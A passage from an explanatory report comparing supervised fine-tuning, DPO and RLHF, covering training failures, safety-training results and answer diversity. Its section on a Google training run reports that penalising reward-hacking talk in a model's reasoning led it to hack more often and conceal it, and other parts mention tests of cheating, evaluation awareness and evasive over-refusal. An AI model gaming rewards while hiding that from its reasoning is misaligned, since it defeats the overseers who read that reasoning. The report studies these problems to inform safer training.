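With ε = 1, a token with p = 0.2 gets a weight k of 2.37, while one with p = 0.99 gets 1.02. A fixed cap on k therefore mostly affects tokens the model was unsure about, even though the programs disagree about equally at every level of confidence. The researchers instead cap k at 1 + λ(1 − p), which allows the same disagreement for nearly every token. This cap gave the best average score on five maths benchmarks for all three models they tested.

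Those were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. The mismatch affects them most because a tiny rounding difference can send a token through different sub-networks. The mismatch can also grow during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) kept it at a safe level by repeatedly halving the learning rate.

The VeXact experiments used maths problems, and neither those experiments nor Yu and colleagues' tests used PPO with a reward model trained on human judgements. RLHF systems that sample and train with different programs have the same mismatch, but it is less clear how much it harms them. SFT and offline DPO avoid it because they don't sample answers during training.

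### How supervised training fails

Supervised runs can also fail, often with less warning. Several passes of SFT over a small dataset can make the model memorise it. The usual sign is a rising loss on held-out answers, but InstructGPT's SFT baseline showed that this sign is unreliable. Narrow data can do more harm, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiments with stored corrections.

DPO training can also diverge, and Lanchantin and colleagues often saw it collapse suddenly. They suspect the cause is the Adam optimizer, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant. When the real gradients are close to zero, this can scale up noise into full-sized steps. Increasing the constant made collapses rarer. In their online maths runs, answers could also suddenly get shorter and earn less reward if the reference model stayed fixed while the policy trained quickly.

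Likelihood displacement, DPO's tendency to make preferred answers less likely along with rejected ones, is harder to notice because the loss still falls. In the earlier example of the two paracetamol answers, with β = 1, if training cuts the probability of the corrected answer from 0.2 to 0.1 and that of the flawed one from 0.8 to 0.05, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.12. But the corrected answer is now half as likely, and 85% of the probability has moved to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

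When training lowers the probability of a preferred answer, the harm depends on which answers gain probability instead. Razin and colleagues call the shift benign if those answers are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their tests with one-word answers, the preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point for every model and pair of words. When "Yes" was preferred over "No", Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it mostly shifted to variants such as "yes". The problem also appeared with a different preference loss and in models that had skipped the initial SFT. *DPO-Shift* reports that preferred answers lost probability on test data as well as on the training pairs.

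Developers can compute Razin and colleagues' similarity measure before training. If h_w is the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred answer and h_l the sum over the rejected one, the measure is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means a greater risk of displacement, but displacement doesn't always happen. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, which kept generating new pairs, the probability of the preferred answers didn't fall much, and adding an SFT term didn't help.

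Repetition is another known failure, seen in Misra and colleagues' experiments with user edits and in Meta's training of Llama 3 with DPO. According to Meta's 2024 report, the tokens that mark the start and end of a message could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly, probably because they appear in both the preferred and rejected answers, so DPO raises and lowers their probability at once. Meta left these tokens out of the loss and added a small SFT term.

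### ORPO's collapse on a small Llama model

A comparison from June 2026 gives a striking example of a supervised method failing where PPO didn't. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained LoRA adapters for three small chat models with six methods. One was ORPO, which uses preference pairs but no reward model, reference model or reinforcement learning. It adds a term to the SFT loss on the preferred answer:

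$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

An answer's odds are P/(1 − P), where P is its probability adjusted for length. The table shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, as judged by GPT-5.4-mini.

| Method | Learning rate | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
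| No further training | | 6.33 | 7.35 | 4.84 |
| PPO | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.23 | 7.37 | 4.94 |
| GRPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.36 | 7.35 | 4.69 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.45 | 7.39 | 4.70 |
| ORPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.12 | 5.41 | 4.70 |

ORPO's learning rate was the highest of the six and ten times DPO's, with the same number of examples per update. That could explain much of the damage, but probably not all of it. OLMo 2's developers used twice that rate for SFT, so it isn't extreme, and the same settings left SmolLM3 almost unharmed. Sinha and colleagues report one score for each model and method, and they didn't run ORPO at DPO's rate or DPO at ORPO's, so the cause could still be a bad setting, a software fault or a real weakness of ORPO.

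PPO's good result may mainly reflect how little it changed the models. Sinha and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using each model's internal activations. For Llama, accuracy was 84.4% before training and 84.7% after PPO, compared with 94.6% after GRPO. For the other two models, PPO made no difference.

### What developers chose

In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 with SFT, best-of-n selection and DPO, partly because more complex reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale, according to its report. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and produced models that followed instructions better.

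Tasks with checkable answers then helped make reinforcement learning much more common. Lanchantin and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 (2025) used GRPO on a large scale for both open-ended and checkable requests. The Allen Institute for AI combined the approaches in OLMo 3, an open model it released in late 2025. It trained the reasoning version with SFT, then DPO, then a modified GRPO with a capped correction for the mismatch between sampling and training software.

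Other developers have dealt with instability through engineering. The Ling team, which trains models with around a trillion parameters, leaves out tokens for which the two programs' results differ too much. DeepSeek-V4 (2026) includes fast calculations whose results don't depend on the batch size, which removes one source of the mismatch.

These recipes show that large reinforcement learning runs can work, but not how many attempts failed first. The method's reputation for instability is still partly deserved, because it has more parts that can break and needs closer monitoring. That is no longer a good reason for a well-equipped developer to avoid it, but it may be for a small team that can't afford repeated runs. SFT on corrections, including training a separate corrector, has the fewest ways to fail partway through. But a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that an SFT run has worked, so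 the team still has to read the model's answers.

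## Effects on behaviour when the methods are compared directly

A low SFT loss or a high reward doesn't guarantee good answers, so the methods have to be compared on how the trained models behave. A fair comparison would train the same starting model with each method, using the same feedback, and test both resulting models on the same questions. Very few studies have done this, and in most the RLHF model was also trained on more data. For example, labellers preferred InstructGPT to its SFT baseline, but InstructGPT had been trained on more data.

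### Refusing harmful requests while staying helpful

Anthropic used both kinds of training on one behaviour in 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a model that would decline harmful requests, without collecting human labels for harmfulness. They relied instead on short written principles, 16 for each stage of training. One principle was for a model to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

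The first stage was supervised correction. A model trained only to be helpful answered about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then had it criticise each answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, repeating this four times. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. They used SFT to train a pretrained model on all the rewrites, along with the helpful model's answers to about 135,000 ordinary prompts to keep the new model useful.

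The second stage was reinforcement learning. The supervised model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues combined these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the combined data, and used it to train the supervised model as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers then talked to the model from each stage and to two RLHF models, choosing between two answers at each turn. One RLHF model was trained on human labels for helpfulness alone, and the other on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the supervised stage, the model was less harmful than the helpfulness-only RLHF model but more harmful than the other, and it was less helpful than both. After the reinforcement learning stage, it was clearly the least harmful of all the models, with little loss of helpfulness.

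So reinforcement learning added a lot to what correction had achieved. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have worked better than further correction, because the second stage started from the first stage's model and used new labels and almost a million extra prompts. Bai and colleagues meant the stages to work together. They used correction to move the model towards acceptable answers so that reinforcement learning would need less searching.

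Reward models trained on human judgements scored corrected answers as more harmless but less helpful with each further rewrite. Writing a critique before rewriting improved the rewrites of small models but made little difference for large ones.

The RLHF model trained on human harmlessness labels often refused by just saying that it couldn't answer, because Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. The constitutional model almost never did this and usually explained its objection. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in the final comparison to prefer such explanations when both answers were equally harmless, which helped the constitutional model's score.

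Too much reinforcement learning could also make the constitutional model overly harsh, or lead it to attach stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues got better answers by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction. When the labelling model reasoned in writing before choosing, they also limited its stated confidence to between 40% and 60%, because the trained model's answers otherwise became more extreme.

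### One set of corrections, three ways to train

Ji and colleagues came closer to a fair test in an appendix to *Aligner*. They had the 7-billion-parameter Aligner rewrite Alpaca-7B's answers to the questions in their training set, then trained models on these corrections in three ways. SFT used only the rewritten answers, while RLHF and DPO treated each rewritten answer as preferred to the original.

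The table gives net win rates in percent against the same model before this training, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. The two Alpaca2 models are Llama 2 models that the researchers had trained to follow instructions. For the largest model, a 13-billion-parameter Aligner generated the corrections, and the published results include only SFT.

| Model | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
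|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | SFT | 14.0 | 63.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | RLHF | −38.9 | 62.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO | −51.3 | 57.1 |
| Alpaca2-13B | SFT | 28.4 | 59.6 |
| Alpaca2-13B | RLHF | 21.6 | 43.9 |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | −9.6 | 68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B | SFT | 8.2 | 61.6 |

All three methods made Alpaca-7B much safer, but only SFT also made it more helpful. RLHF did far better with the 13-billion-parameter model, where it raised helpfulness instead of lowering it, but it still trailed SFT on average in both helpfulness and harmlessness. On the BeaverTails questions alone, RLHF improved helpfulness more than SFT did (46.0 against 34.7) but improved harmlessness much less (20.2 against 49.4).

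As in the comparison with Aligner, RLHF and DPO pushed the models towards cautious answers. Ji and colleagues suggest that fitting a reward model and then optimising against it loses information that SFT takes directly from the target. A related possibility is that the corrected answer, usually the more cautious one, was preferred in every comparison. A reward model could learn from this that more caution is always better, much as it can learn that longer answers are always better. SFT does not reward answers for being more cautious than the corrections.

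The scoring also exaggerates the loss of helpfulness. Both sets of questions test how models handle harmful requests, and the GPT-4 judge was told to ignore safety when it rated helpfulness. A model that rightly refused to explain how to hurt someone could therefore be rated less helpful than one that explained it. The −38.9 figure doesn't show that the RLHF model had become less useful for ordinary requests.

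This is still the most direct comparison of the methods on identical corrections, and it favours SFT. But it comes from one team that was promoting a correction-based method, and the models it used are now very old. A model wrote the corrections, and the drafts came from Alpaca-7B, so the 13-billion-parameter model was learning from another model's mistakes rather than its own.

In a second experiment, which was more favourable to RLHF, Ji and colleagues put Alpaca2-7B through three rounds of RLHF and, separately, three rounds of DPO. With ordinary preference data, the model became more helpful but its answers stayed unsafe. When they instead used pairs made of the model's own answers and an Aligner's corrections of them, the model also became safer, and its helpfulness rose in every round. The corrections may have worked well because they addressed the mistakes of the model being trained.

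### What reinforcement learning added to Gemini

A test on much newer models also suggests that SFT can produce most of the change in behaviour. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash using only Google's SFT data. The team compared these models with the released versions, which had gone through all of Google's later training, including reinforcement learning.

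The tests covered unsafe answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and decisions in moral dilemmas about AI behaviour. They also measured how often the models seemed to detect that they were being tested. In another test, the models had to speed up a program, and a grading model checked whether they had cheated. The team also ran 50,000 anonymised user prompts through the models and looked for bad behaviour.

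The SFT-only models behaved very similarly to the released ones throughout. The team hadn't expected this and now plans to try changing Gemini's behaviour at the SFT stage.

One reader replied that Google might simply be bad at reinforcement learning for safety. The objection is fair, because the experiment covers only one company's later training, and another company's could change more. Google DeepMind also warns against applying the finding to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

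It is unclear, too, how much of the behaviour came from SFT and how much from pretraining, since the team didn't report results for the pretrained models alone. They also didn't say who or what wrote the SFT targets. If the targets came from earlier models that had gone through RLHF, the SFT-only models could have inherited some of RLHF's effects. The targets were for general training and weren't necessarily corrections of Gemini's own answers.

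### Honesty and sycophancy

Both methods can make a model less honest. Supervised fine-tuning on clinicians' edits taught models to state facts that weren't in the patient's records, and rewarding GPT-4o for users' approval probably contributed to its sycophancy. But neither case compared the two methods on the same feedback.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and others, gives some indirect evidence because AI agents could choose the training method. The agents' task was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, unsupported claims and concealing uncertainty (answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance).

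Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the scores and tried again. They couldn't use answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten problems, and their best method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method did better than the best human one. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

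The agents tended to settle on one kind of training for each problem:

| Behaviour | Training the agents favoured |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Training on the model's own non-sycophantic answers (98% of proposals) |
| Power seeking | Preference optimisation, mostly DPO (95% of proposals) |
| Concealing uncertainty | SFT at first, then preference optimisation |
| Complying with jailbreaks | Safety fine-tuning combined with direct edits to the model's internal "refusal direction"; some agents later moved from SFT to preference optimisation |

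These shares describe the methods the agents proposed, which may differ from the methods that scored best. But the most commonly proposed families made up 98% of proposals for sycophancy and 95% for power seeking, so the winning methods for those behaviours very probably came from them. For concealing uncertainty and jailbreaks, the agents switched from SFT to preference optimisation because it scored better, which is close to a direct comparison of the two.

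The 98% figure for sycophancy is weaker evidence for SFT than it appears. Chen and colleagues think the agents were following the dominant literature, and a well-known earlier study had reduced sycophancy with SFT. In two of the sycophancy runs, the agents' best methods also closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one.

The study provides little evidence about RLHF. None of the main approaches in the table uses a learned reward model, and half an hour of training leaves little time for a method in which the model has to generate its own answers. The target models were small, mostly with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

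In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet could change only the data, not the training method. Its best dataset had about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Chen and colleagues contrast the dataset's size with the more than 1.4 million human comparisons used for Llama 2-Chat. Sonnet chose the dataset by its score on that same audit, which probably inflates the result, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours Sonnet was trying to fix. The early version had also already received some supervised alignment training.

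### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Reinforcement learning can also hide a behaviour without removing it. In October 2026 Google described a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen the drop in hacking-related words and concluded that the penalty was working.

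If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would quadruple from about 11 to about 46, while disclosed hacks would fall only from about 89 to about 80.

Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. The model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

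Neither run used SFT, so this isn't evidence that supervised correction is safer. If an editor deleted every mention of a shortcut from the reasoning but left the faulty solution alone, SFT on the edited text would presumably also teach the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. An editor who fixed the solution would be correcting the use of the shortcut.

### Prompts unlike the training data

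No dataset covers everything users will ask, so it matters how well each method's effects carry over to new kinds of prompt. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by comparing SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, using models based on LLaMA 7B.

In one set of tests, models trained to summarise Reddit posts were tested on news articles. In another, models trained on one collection of instructions were tested on two others. AlpacaEval was the easier of the two, and the harder one contained instructions with several steps that often built on one another. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer.

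RLHF beat SFT on every test, whether the prompts were familiar or new, but that alone doesn't mean it generalises better. If one model's win rate falls from 60% on familiar prompts to 50% on new ones, and another's falls from 45% to 35%, the first model does better on both kinds of prompt, but both lose 10 points. Kirk and colleagues call this loss the generalisation gap.

SFT and RLHF had about the same generalisation gap on news articles and on AlpacaEval, and RLHF's was clearly smaller only on the instructions with several steps. RLHF's win rate against the SFT model was also about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions. The claim in the study's abstract that RLHF generalises better, especially when prompts change a lot, therefore depends heavily on one test set.

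The reward model seems to have transferred well to news articles. It predicted people's choices between summaries 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news articles, where people also agreed with one another less. Best-of-16, which can only choose among the SFT model's answers, had the same generalisation gap as SFT. Kirk and colleagues therefore conclude that its losses on news articles came from the SFT model and not from the reward model. This fits the earlier argument that judging answers is easier to learn than writing them.

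The methods didn't have equal data here either. The SFT summariser learned from about 120,000 posts with summaries. The RLHF summariser started from that model and also used about 64,000 human comparisons. The SFT targets weren't corrections of the model's outputs, so the study can't show how well a model generalises from having its own mistakes fixed.

Later theory supports the idea that RLHF can generalise, but doesn't compare it with SFT. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) assume that the reward is a linear function of an answer's features and that the data cover the important features. They prove that the generalisation error then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves the bound. Results of this type normally concern new prompts from the same source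 as the training data, which is easier than moving from Reddit to the news.

### Correcting harmful examples instead of deleting them

If developers fine-tune a model on bad medical advice, it may also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) found that correcting the bad examples is a better remedy than deleting them.

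Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. Before training, he either deleted some of the bad answers or had Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite replace them with accurate answers to the same questions. Each version trained for the same number of steps. The table shows how often each version gave misaligned answers to 56 unrelated questions, averaged over three training runs.

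| Share of bad answers treated | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers beat deleting them by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2). The effect of deletion was small and could have been zero. When only 10% of the bad answers were treated, the advantage of correction could have been due to chance, but at 50% it was clear. Correction also beat deletion with a second base model, Gemma 4 12B, and with bad financial advice.

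Correction must do more than dilute the bad advice. Correcting a quarter of it leaves 5,137 bad answers among 13,698 examples, or 37.5%, while deleting the same quarter leaves 42.9% because the dataset shrinks. Deleting half lowers the share to 33.3%, but that model still gave misaligned answers 26.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% after correcting a quarter.

Epifano also deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of good answers to different medical questions. The rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. So any good medical advice seems to help. Good answers to the poisoned questions may help more, but this second difference was less consistent when he repeated the experiment.

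The content of the replacement also seems to matter. When Epifano had a tenth of the bad answers reworded but not corrected, the rate was 29.6%, no better than leaving them alone. On 200 medical questions kept out of training, correcting a quarter of the bad answers also raised the average quality score (out of 100) by 12.9 points more than deleting them did.

Corrections could also repair a model that had already learned from the bad advice. A short round of training on them lowered the misalignment rate by 12.5 points more than the same amount of training on ordinary conversations did. In this case, the corrections worked equally well whether they answered the original questions or other medical ones.

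These experiments had no reinforcement learning arm, and deletion is a poor substitute for one because it only stops SFT from making a bad answer more likely, while reinforcement learning can make that answer less likely. Epifano cites one relevant result for preference data, in which Xiao and Aranguri changed the pairs most responsible for a harmful behaviour. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced the behaviour more than removing the pairs did, but only for the largest number of pairs they tried.

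### How varied the answers are

RLHF should also leave less variety in a model's answers than SFT. Suppose a post has three good summaries and the training data contain each equally often. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each summary a third of the time. Now suppose the reward model scores one summary slightly higher than the other two, by 0.2. With the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, the best policy for the RLHF objective multiplies that summary's odds by e⁴, or about 55, and produces it 96% of the time.

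Kirk and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. RLHF produced much less variety than SFT in both wording and meaning. There was no real difference in how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another, which was the third measure.

The RLHF model's summaries of different posts also resembled one another slightly more than the SFT model's did. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but mostly avoided this, so reinforcement learning itself must have contributed.

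Kirk and colleagues found that raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, made summaries worse and even less varied, although it would be expected to preserve variety. They don't explain why, but this is possibly because a real training run may stop far from the best policy.

These findings may not apply to longer answers. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, but their measures were designed for short texts and can be misleading when one model writes more than another. According to the abstract of *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, SFT and reward-based training affect variety differently depending on whether one measures single-token predictions or complete answers.

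Less variety in a model's outputs is harmless when a user asks for a fact, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol, but it is a drawback for writing stories and for methods such as best-of-n and GRPO, which depend on differences between samples.

SFT on corrections could lose variety as well. The SFT summariser learned from many people's writing, but corrections from a single editor or model might give every answer the same style. When Bai and colleagues used more principles to guide the revisions, the answers became more varied, though no less harmful by their reward model's scores.
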